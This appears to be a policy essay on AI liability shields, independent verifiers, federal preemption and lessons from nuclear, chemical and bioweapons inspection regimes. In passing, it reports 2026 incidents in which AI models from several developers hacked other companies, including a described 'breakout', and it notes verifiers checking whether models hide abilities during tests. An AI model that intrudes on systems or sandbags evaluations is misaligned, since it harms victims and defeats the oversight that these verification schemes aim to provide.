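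To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. It would lose the shield only if it caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. The protocol had to state "whether and how" outsiders would assess the risks, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that no outsiders would.

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, and its spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing serious harm (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when its activity is highly dangerous (*Illinois is OpenAI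 and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). Requiring victims to prove recklessness would therefore have put them in a worse position than, for instance, the neighbours of a company that uses explosives.

In May OpenAI reversed itself. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor," according to a report by the newsletter Transformer reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to consistent safety rules, and that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor.

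This explanation is hard to accept, because the bill consisted of little except the liability shield. Developers had to publish a safety protocol only if they wanted the shield, so without it the bill would have required almost nothing. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's code or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom the previous August to recognise the same two alternatives in California. It had already signed the European code, so it could probably have qualified for the shield without changing its practices.

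The bill never left committee. On 22 May, the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

OpenAI kept supporting verification after it gave up the liability shield. Both it and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which requires audits and offers no safe harbour. The X Radio reported an amendment stating that SB 315 does not create a way for private citizens to sue, which leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. This is a much smaller concession than immunity, because a victim who could already sue for negligence still can.

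### Shields that depend on a verifier

According to Weil, California's SB 813 would have protected developers from injury suits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. The idea came from the nonprofit Fathom, which says it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers, rather than from the companies it would have protected. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September as a way to designate independent assessors, so its endorsement is weak evidence of how much it wanted the liability protection.

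Connecticut chose weaker protection. The state Senate removed a "safe harbor program" from an early version of the 2026 AI bill and added a pilot program for independent verification, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The amended bill became law in May. According to the auditing firm BABL AI, it lets a company use its verification as evidence when someone sues it over an injury or property damage, but not when the state brings a case. The verification might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, but the jury could still find it liable.

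Before the trial programme began, the legislature replaced it with a substantially similar one as part of a consumer protection bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The new programme runs from October 2027 to March 2031, and the state can approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own way of measuring it, so two certificates could mean quite different things. That is tolerable while a certificate is only evidence, because the victim's lawyer can challenge the standard behind it, but it would be much more dangerous if the certificate ended the case.

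Anthropic's June 2026 framework states that compliance with a federal law should not in itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. Anthropic also wants Congress not to interfere with ordinary injury claims in state courts. A developer could still tell a jury that it had passed its audits, but Anthropic would allow no stronger protection than that.

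### Who is immune under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, nobody could sue a licensed verifier (IVO) for negligence if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from the IVO's wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. The bill takes its definition of misconduct from the law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines, under which the victim must show that the defendant intended to achieve a wrongful purpose.

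A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not recover anything from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately lied about the model, because the exception to its immunity does not cover property. The bill prohibits such lies and lets the government revoke the IVO's licence. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office leaves out the immunity, although IAPP's *A view from DC* noted a liability shield for verifiers in the sponsors' earlier draft.

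There is a reasonable argument for giving IVOs immunity. An IVO with $20 million in assets could pay only a tiny fraction of a $500 billion loss, so victims give up very little. If such a loss had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the IVO's expected payment would be at most $200,000 a year. Yet the possibility of bankruptcy over one missed flaw could deter good organisations from applying for a licence, and the bill's upper tier depends on their applying. The risk of losing its licence probably gives an IVO a stronger reason to be careful than the risk of a lawsuit. But this argument doesn't require full immunity. Capping liability at the amount of insurance an IVO can buy would also keep it solvent, and would give its insurer a reason to check its work. The bill gives no immunity to the auditors who do the annual compliance audits unless they are also licensed IVOs.

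None of the bill's nine sections gives developers immunity, a safe harbour, a liability cap or a presumption in their favour. The bill's exception for general state laws covers ordinary negligence law.

A developer's lawyers might still try to use the bill's preemption clause as a defence. The clause covers any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that creates a new disclosure obligation. A developer could cite *Riegel* to argue that a verdict against it for failing to disclose a danger is such a requirement. The exception for general laws should defeat this argument, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence, like Anthropic's, stating that the Act does not displace injury claims.

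### Whether the trade is worth making

The case for giving firms liability protection in exchange for verification starts from Shavell's limit. If a firm can pay for only a tenth of the harm from a disaster, the fear of lawsuits gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent one. Replacing that weak incentive with good inspections might make everyone safer.

In the worked example, victims of the $500 billion disaster could recover $50 billion and would bear the other $450 billion. With a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, their average loss is $4.5 billion a year. If the firm is immune, they bear the whole $500 billion. They then come out ahead only if inspection cuts the annual probability from 1 percent to below 0.9 percent, which a competent inspector might well achieve.

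The trade is much worse for smaller disasters. If the harm were $40 billion, the firm could pay for all of it, so the trade would leave victims financially worse off even if inspection prevented nine disasters in ten. In practice, most people would rather avoid an injury than receive damages for it. SB 3444's shield began at $1 billion of property damage, so it covered many disasters that a large developer could afford to pay for. Covering such disasters is hard to avoid, because protection is valuable to a firm mainly when victims would otherwise have received the firm's money.

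Protection from liability can also make a disaster more likely. Inspectors check the precautions written into the rules, whereas liability gives a firm a reason to take any precaution that works. In *Wyeth* the Court reasoned that manufacturers know more than the FDA about their drugs, especially after the drugs go on sale, and that lawsuits reveal hidden dangers. Both points apply more strongly to AI, where a developer may change its model every few weeks. A law that grants immunity in exchange for audits also gives up a form of outside inspection, since a court hearing a lawsuit can order a company to hand over internal documents and punish it for refusing.

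Shavell concluded in a 1984 article on liability and regulation that society often needs both, because liability works poorly against firms that cannot pay and regulation works poorly when regulators know too little. The weakest form of protection from liability, which counts a good audit as evidence of care, fits this conclusion best. It gives an honest developer some credit for the audit, while a developer that hid a problem from its auditor still has to face a jury.

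Developers have supported audits without stronger protection from liability, so legislators have little reason to offer it to OpenAI or Anthropic. Stronger protection might persuade companies that have stayed silent on the FRONTIER Act, but none of them has publicly given liability as its reason for not supporting the Act.

### What insurers will cover

Some insurers sell policies for particular AI failures, but others have been removing AI from their general business policies. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked American regulators to let them exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

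One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures AI agents for losses of up to $50 million if they pass an audit against its own standard. According to press reports in October 2025, OpenAI had no more than $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. That is 0.06 percent of the $500 billion disaster, so requiring developers to buy all the insurance on offer would not come close to solving Shavell's problem.

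Nuclear insurance was also far too small in 1957, and AI developers could enlarge their own coverage with a pool like the nuclear operators'. If six developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion after a catastrophe at any of the others, victims could recover up to $50 billion from the pool as well as the responsible firm's own $50 billion. Developers would resist this unless Congress capped their total liability in return, as it did for the nuclear industry.

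If each of the other five developers had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe in any year, a developer would expect to pay $0.5 billion a year for its competitors' accidents. An inspection system that halved their risk would save it $0.25 billion a year. The developer would have a financial reason to want its competitors inspected thoroughly by competent inspectors.

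## Shared reputation and the threat of stricter rules

A competitor's accident can cost a firm money even without an insurance pool. Barnett and King collect examples from the stock market in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them. Customers and regulators often can't tell which firms are careful, so they become warier of the whole industry.

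An accident also makes harsh legislation more likely, so firms often have both reasons to support inspection. But a firm that fears a competitor's accident wants inspections that prevent accidents, whereas a firm that fears legislation wants whatever will satisfy legislators, which may be much weaker.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The Price-Anderson Act had already tied them together financially, since every operator could owe money after an accident at any plant.

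INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other utilities to examine how a plant is run. Its reports are confidential, but chief executives meet every year in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, if a plant doesn't improve, INPO takes the problem to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new executives or a shutdown. INPO's ratings also affect what the plant pays for insurance. When some members challenged INPO in its first five years, senior executives conducted a review and gave it more authority.

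The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania came under most of this pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed it in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and within months the company's president and chairman had left.

INPO cannot fine anyone, so it depends partly on the NRC, which can. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered one of the plants to shut down.

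American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 percent by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but owners had other reasons to run their plants more, and a reactor's output is only a rough guide to its safety. Stronger evidence comes from the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

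The utilities therefore accepted deeper inspection than the law required, but they kept it private and under their own control. The secrecy suggests that they wanted to prevent accidents, since a confidential report does little to reassure the public. It also makes INPO weak evidence that shared reputation makes firms want binding verification.

A voluntary system works only while every firm feels that other firms' failures could hurt it. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An accident at one of the others could still hurt every established operator, which gives those operators a reason to want a law that covers newcomers.

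### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar problem after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as planning for emergencies and reducing waste, but each company chose its own targets.

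| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Visiting teams of INPO staff and outside peers | The company itself, in a yearly report signed by its chief executive |
| What can follow a bad result? | Pressure from other executives, an appeal to the board, costlier insurance, a referral to the NRC | Offers of help; expulsion in theory, though CMA had expelled nobody |

One CMA board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox tested whether it worked, using reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

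Members were larger and better known than other chemical companies, as one would expect if they had more reputation to lose. They also polluted more for their size and sector. After 1990, the yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

King and Lenox hesitate to conclude that the programme made members worse. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly. Members' slower progress relative to their sectors was also no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, partly because few companies joined or left. Still, they found no sign that joining made a company clean up faster.

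Barnett and King found that the programme did protect the industry's reputation. After Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company hurt other chemical companies' share prices more than before, but this effect shrank once Responsible Care began. A chemical company with a bad reputation can change public opinion without changing its plants, whereas a fishing fleet that overfishes runs out of fish whatever the public believes.

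CMA also faced the threat of legislation. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) notes that CMA drafted the programme while Congress was debating amendments to the Clean Air Act, which went on to require similar plans for preventing accidents. The programme therefore did not prevent a compulsory version, if that was CMA's aim.

The industry later accepted that self-assessment was not enough. By 2002 it had introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and over the next few years it required members to hire outside auditors to certify their management systems. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reported that the reforms seemed to have helped, and that participants were more likely than before to have management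 systems that reduced toxic waste. But certification only requires a company to have a system for managing pollution, which is easier than meeting a limit on its emissions.

### Whether AI developers are hostages of each other

AI developers' reputations are less closely tied together than nuclear operators' are. When the government restricted Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, competing models stayed on sale, so Anthropic's rivals may have gained customers. A developer that expects to profit from a competitor's trouble has little reason to help prevent it.

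The incidents that became public that summer were harder to blame on one company. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models carried out intrusions, and news outlets reported similar cases at Meta (CNN, August 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) and Google (The Indian Express, September 2026, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms" in general and asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

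The timing was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public. In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's frontier safety law, saying it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) doubted that safety was its only motive. But a company worried about its industry's reputation would ask for such rules, because raising its own standards would not protect it if another developer had an accident.

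An AI version of INPO would be hard to build. Utilities in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so a utility that shared its mistakes with the others lost few customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. King and Lenox also point out that antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a common code. Developers that want their competitors inspected therefore have more reason than the utilities did to ask the government to do it.

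### When the alternative gets worse

The threat of a stricter rule can change a firm's position even if its reputation is secure. In the running example, a firm earns a profit of 100 with no rule, 90 under a proposed inspection rule and 60 under a stricter one. AI developers also face the threat of a ban, which would end the business and leave a profit of 0, and of a patchwork of state rules, which in this example costs the firm 2 per state.

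| What the firm expects if the federal bill fails | Expected profit | Does it support the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | No |
| A 10 percent chance of the stricter rule | 96 | No |
| A 30 percent chance of the stricter rule | 88 | Yes |
| A 10 percent chance of the stricter rule and a 7 percent chance of a ban | 89 | Yes |
| Differing rules in six states | 88 | Only if the bill displaces them |

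Each percentage point of risk that a ban will pass lowers the firm's expected earnings by 1, compared with 0.4 for the stricter rule, so even an unlikely ban can affect its decision. State rules work differently because the federal bill may leave them in place. If it does, the firm has to comply with both and earns 78, which is less than the 88 it would earn if the bill failed. Differing state laws therefore make developers want a federal law only if it preempts the state laws.

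### From voluntary cooperation to mandatory rules

Hundreds of state bills were pending when OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in March 2025. Developers that shared models would get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Insurance Journal that part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI was asking for preemption, the most valuable part of a federal law, without accepting a duty to be inspected.

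In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November Republicans were trying again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Meanwhile, California and New York passed frontier safety laws, and the Illinois legislature added compulsory audits in spring 2026.

The White House could still slow the spread. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Although the letter stopped the bill, Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator.

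With federal legislation stuck, Lehane turned to what he called "reverse federalism". According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, OpenAI would lobby states to adopt similar laws, creating a national standard without Congress. This fits the table, because complying with the same rule in six states costs a developer little more than complying with it in one. But the strategy also led OpenAI to endorse the Illinois audits, a pleasant surprise even to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

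OpenAI had taken that position by mid-July, before the Hugging Face attack became public, so the attack cannot explain it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Administration officials considered making developers get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug. In June, the order against Fable showed that the government might act without a new law.

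The summer's incidents raised the pressure further. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules because, Lehane wrote, the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Other developments that month made the alternative to a moderate law look worse:

- Hawley planned an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.
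- Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would also override state AI laws.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason (November 2026), in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, describes it as outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development.

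The proposed ban probably had little to do with OpenAI's change of position. Sanders was still preparing the bill when OpenAI made its appeal, and the bill has not become law. Its main effect may be to make an audit requirement look moderate. In November Casar made it a priority for the next Congress to ban only AI that builds better AI. This narrower ban seems more likely to worry developers, because they already use AI for a growing share of their research.

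A strict federal law was still far from certain in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before the election. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Even after the Democrats' gains in November, Trump could veto a strict bill until January 2029. The inequality predicts the direction of OpenAI's shift quite well, but fear of Congress alone seems too weak to explain the size of the shift.

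### Audits in exchange for state law

The June draft of the Great American AI Act offered developers three years without state laws on AI development in return for federal audits. Among its sponsors, Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and Trahan had wanted more oversight. Bullock's joke that everyone hated the draft refers to the concessions each of them made.

The best argument for a national rule is that the federal government can run an audit system better than a state can. Bullock points out that Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency clear power to define them. Developers pay the auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and remove the bad ones. It could also demand better disclosures than California gets from xAI, whose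 published safety framework Bullock calls "barebones". Building the expertise would take years, so Bullock wants the government to start before an emergency.

Yet Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good because its preemption was too broad. Courts would probably look at a state law's effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal meat inspection law preempted a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A state law on chatbots could likewise be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

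More than 20 groups and individuals made a broader objection in a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wanted compulsory independent audits under government standards, but they also wanted states to be free to set stricter requirements. They wrote that Congress should not give up "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

A federal minimum would protect the public better than a limit on what states can do, if the states use their freedom well. But it would give developers much less reason to support the bill, because they would still face different rules in different states.

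The FRONTIER Act came closer to the trade Bullock considered reasonable, because it would override only state rules on subjects it covers itself. But it lacks the draft's three-year limit, so Bullock's other worry, that Congress would freeze a 2026 standard while models kept improving, applies even more strongly. States have passed AI safety laws much more easily than Congress has, so a permanent ban on stronger state audits could be harmful.

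Congress could restore the time limit and delay preemption until licensed verifiers are inspecting developers. Otherwise developers might escape state audits before federal ones begin. A developer that mainly wants consistent rules should accept the delay, while one that mainly wants to avoid audits would probably resist it.

### Changed beliefs or changed odds

OpenAI may have asked for binding rules because it came to see its models as more dangerous, or because it expected worse laws. The summer's incidents gave it both reasons, so its September statements don't show how much each reason mattered.

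The company's retreat from licensing between 2023 and 2025 favours the political explanation, because AI models became much more capable in those years, which should have made a worried company want more oversight. If it keeps supporting audits when Congress loses interest, that would be good evidence that its beliefs have changed. Its endorsement of parts of the FRONTIER Act, despite the Speaker's opposition, is modest early evidence of such a change.

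Comparing companies helps a little to explain support for the bill. Google and Meta also had incidents and faced the same Congress, but neither seems to have endorsed it. An incident and a political threat are therefore not enough to produce support. The companies must also differ in how burdensome they expect the rule to be or in how seriously they take the danger.

Dated internal records would be more revealing. If OpenAI's managers decided to support mandatory rules after reading their own engineers' account of the Hugging Face attack, but before the public heard about it, changed beliefs would be the better explanation. If they decided after a briefing on polls or pending bills, a change in the odds of stricter rules would better explain the decision. Hawley's investigation could uncover such records, although the questions reported so far concern the attack and OpenAI's response to it.

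A company can also show what it believes by paying for safety measures that no law requires. A developer that thinks its models are dangerous should commission deeper audits immediately and act on the findings, whatever Congress does, while one that only fears a worse law can wait for the vote.

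## Trade secrets and the burden of inspection

A developer that would otherwise support inspection may still refuse it to protect its trade secrets. In the running example, the firm's profit under the proposed rule, V, is 90, and the firm supports the rule if a stricter one is more than 25 percent likely. If there is also a 5 percent chance that an inspector leaks a secret worth 400, V falls by 20 to 70 and the threshold rises to 75 percent, assuming that the stricter rule would not expose the secret as well. With a 10 percent chance of a leak, V falls to 50, which is less than the firm would earn under the stricter rule, so the threat of that rule could not make it support inspection, however likely the rule was.

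American drug companies are a good test of this because they supported one weapons treaty that let inspectors into their plants but resisted most of the inspections proposed under another. Their association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), backed ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 but opposed routine visits under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The chemical treaty covers many drug factories because companies make most medicines by chemical processes, as Rosenberg pointed out in *Allergic Reaction*, a 2001 essay defending the inspections proposed under the biological treaty.

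### The biological protocol and its visits

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol to add them. Checking for biological weapons is harder than checking for chemical weapons because the equipment that grows anthrax can also make vaccines, yogurt and beer. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, noted that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a biological arsenal within weeks.

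In August 2000, members of PhRMA and of the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted a strong protocol, published joint recommendations in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues. The table draws on that paper and on Tucker's account.

| Element of the protocol | What triggers it | PhRMA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Annual declaration | Having a facility that could make weapons, such as a vaccine plant | Accepted |
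| Random visit | Selection by lot from the declared sites | Opposed |
| Clarification visit | An error, gap or oddity in a declaration | Opposed |
| Challenge investigation | An accusation that a member has broken the treaty | Accepted, if three-quarters of the governing council approved |

*Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (Woollett 1998) lists PhRMA's main worries as lost secrets, unfair damage to companies' reputations and expensive new regulation. PhRMA also argued that visits to declared sites were unlikely to detect or deter a violation. History counts against this claim, because the Soviet Union and Iraq both hid weapons work behind apparently commercial plants. Random visits would have made that cover riskier to use, even if they might not have found the weapons.

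PhRMA gave up little by accepting challenge investigations. It assumed that nobody could show probable cause against a legitimate drug company. CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) reports that no member state had requested a challenge inspection in the seven years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

The drug industry already had bad experience with foreign weapons inspectors. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological facilities, mainly to settle suspicions about the old Soviet programme. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. The State Department coordinated the visit badly, which left drug companies warier of any inspection the government might arrange. Russia kept American and British visitors out of suspicious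 areas at its own sites.

PhRMA later warned that a hostile government might request a visit to an American plant to harass it, steal its secrets, or retaliate for an inspection on that government's own soil. After the Pfizer visit this was a reasonable fear, much like the German nuclear companies' fear of Soviet-bloc inspectors. But it is an argument only against visits that governments can request. Nobody can aim a random visit at a particular company, and receiving one doesn't imply an accusation.

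### Secrets, existing inspections and the missing reward

A drug company's microbes are unusually easy to steal because a thief can grow more from a sample. A chemical sample may show what a plant makes, but a sample of a production microbe can contain the means of making the product. Tucker reported that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin were valued at over $1 billion.

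Even so, random visits would probably have cost the average plant little. Sweden proposed 50 a year worldwide, ten in each of five regions. If the Western region had 500 declared sites, each would have had a 2 percent chance of a visit in any year. If a site held a $1 billion secret and one visit in 100 leaked it, the expected loss would have been $200,000 a year. Developing countries wanted to allocate visits by the number of declared sites, which might have sent 40 of the 50 to the West and raised the expected loss to $800,000. The negotiators' chairman also removed the worst danger in his March 2001 compromise text by prohibiting inspectors from taking samples on these visits.

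Drug companies were already showing their secrets to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). CSIS compared the two kinds of inspection and found the FDA's more demanding in most of the ways that affect secrets. FDA inspectors can ask for any archived document, and a company can't cover its equipment or have a say in who inspects it. But a company that accepts FDA inspection gets something very valuable in return, because it can't sell its drugs otherwise. It also deals with American officials, who are less likely than foreign inspectors to have ties to an overseas competitor.

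The chemical treaty limited trade with non-members, which gave American companies a reason to want their country to join. The biological protocol offered no similar reward, and the main trade dispute in its negotiations was over developing countries' demand to end export controls. Companies also faced little threat of a stricter rule if the protocol failed. In the inequality, N was higher than V and q was close to zero, so even a modest risk to secrets was enough for companies to oppose the protocol.

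The chemical treaty also placed a smaller burden on drug companies in particular. Many of their plants only had to file a short declaration and faced a small chance of inspection, whereas the biological protocol would have focused on vaccine plants and others that grow dangerous microbes. PhRMA's support for the chemical treaty therefore shows that its members would tolerate inspections of peripheral parts of their business, but it is weaker evidence that they would have welcomed inspections of the core parts on better terms.

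### Managed access and trial inspections

The chemical companies had more secrets at stake under the chemical treaty than the drug companies did, and in 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto still expected to lose some of them. The industry then became less fearful because it helped write the rules on what inspectors could see and tried out the inspections before the treaty took effect.

In 1978, American negotiators invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise them. One result was managed access, under which inspectors and their hosts negotiate access to each sensitive area. A plant manager may turn off computers, lock up documents, cover equipment with cloth and specify where inspectors take samples. In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. For example, a company that covers a reaction temperature gauge could open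 its purchase records to show that it never bought the ingredients for nerve gas.

PhRMA supported managed access for biology too, but wanted the inspected company to have the final decision on what was proprietary and therefore on what to share. The 2000 joint paper also proposed that site managers, not government officials, make these decisions, but it kept the duty to offer an alternative. Inspection depends on that duty, because without it a guilty company could withhold evidence by calling it a trade secret.

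In a trial inspection, a company opens a working plant to a team acting as international inspectors. The chemical association had completed seven by 1997, when its president said the treaty would protect confidential business information. CSIS credits the trials with teaching the industry that inspections would not compromise its secrets. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the plants had volunteered and may have had less to hide than others, and the inspectors in a rehearsal had little to gain from stealing anything.

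PhRMA, the drug companies' association, asked White House staff for an American negotiating position in September 1997, but officials settled one in January 1998 without consulting it. They ruled out random visits, as PhRMA wanted, but proposed compulsory clarification visits, which it disliked. Tucker blamed the lack of consultation for an increasingly hostile relationship. The lack of consultation probably hardened PhRMA's position but cannot have created it, because PhRMA had already set out its worries about inspections in May 1996.

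Other countries did run trials of the biological visits. Rosenberg counted 12 during the negotiations, and all concluded that the hosts could protect confidential information. None was an official American trial, although a 1999 law required the US government to hold them. CSIS found that both the Clinton and Bush administrations had ignored the law. American drug companies therefore had little evidence from their own plants to weigh against the Pfizer visit.

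### The American rejection

The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, arguing that the inspections could not establish whether a country was complying, that they would expose defence and business secrets, and that the text would help countries such as Iran to attack export controls. That December it also proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

Industry is only a small part of the explanation. Tucker wrote that the departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce had opposed random visits for years, partly to protect military and biodefence sites. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American defence researchers had built a small bomb designed to disperse biological agents. The government said the work was purely defensive, but it had an obvious reason not to want foreign inspectors.

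Rosenberg argued that officials had encouraged companies to complain and then hid their own concerns behind the complaints. She was campaigning for the protocol, but the timing supports her view. By mid-2001 the chairman's text exempted most drug factories from declaration, and the industry's associations had stopped taking a public position. Her claim that European drug companies had cooperated is harder to accept in full, since their trade group EuropaBio also objected to routine inspection.

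The United States complained that the protocol was both too weak and too intrusive. These complaints did not quite contradict each other, because the United States had itself insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites, a ban on sampling in routine visits and host-country control of access. Each change protected secrets but also gave critics another reason to say that inspections would miss cheating.

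### The industry experts' plan of 2004

Fourteen drug and biotechnology experts, most of them industry veterans, thought the industry had given up too easily. They met at CSIS in 2004 to design inspections that would protect trade secrets and still detect a weapons programme. One of them, Carpenter, rated the difficulty of monitoring at 1 for nuclear weapons, 10 to 100 for chemical weapons and 100 to 1,000 for biological weapons.

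Although they worried about the burden on companies, they proposed a longer inspection than the failed protocol had offered. Its routine visits would have sent four inspectors for two days, while they wanted six to eight inspectors for about five days. A short visit can leave an honest company under suspicion. If an inspector can report only that a plant could make weapons, and not whether it does, the report damages the company's reputation without showing that it did anything wrong.

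Under their method, inspectors would look for inconsistencies by comparing overlapping records with what they saw on the plant floor and what staff told them in interviews. An employee who could not describe a routine task, or a clinic with unusual preparations for exposure to disease, would prompt more questions. The company could black out secrets that had nothing to do with the treaty and cover a limited amount of equipment if it explained why. Inspectors would automatically sample only the final product, which the company sells anyway. They would ask for samples from earlier in the process, which might contain a valuable microbe, only when nothing else had resolved their doubts.

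The plan is a useful model because it starts with documents and interviews and leaves the most valuable secret until last. But it was a proposal for tests, and its authors were not speaking for PhRMA. One of them said that American companies had "nothing to gain and everything to lose" by hosting a trial.

### What an AI verifier would see

A frontier model is more like the insulin microbe than a chemical, because anyone who copies its weights has the product and can run it without the developer's safeguards. A verifier also needs evidence other than the weights, and each kind could leak something different.

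| What the verifier examines | What it helps to establish | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model can do without safeguards, and whether it is hiding abilities during tests | The whole product |
| Training records | Whether the developer trained the model as it claimed, and whether it ran other large training jobs | Methods that competitors could copy, and private data |
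| Internal use | Whether staff run unreleased models with weaker controls | Unannounced abilities and business plans |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedures | Research ideas and weak points in security |

The weights are the most valuable item but may be the easiest to protect, because they are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes two terabytes. If the verifier's connection could send out only one gigabyte a day, copying the model would take about five and a half years. Compression would shorten that, but a verifier can also test a model without having a copy. A training method is much harder to protect because it may fit on one page, and an assessor could remember it and later work for a competitor.

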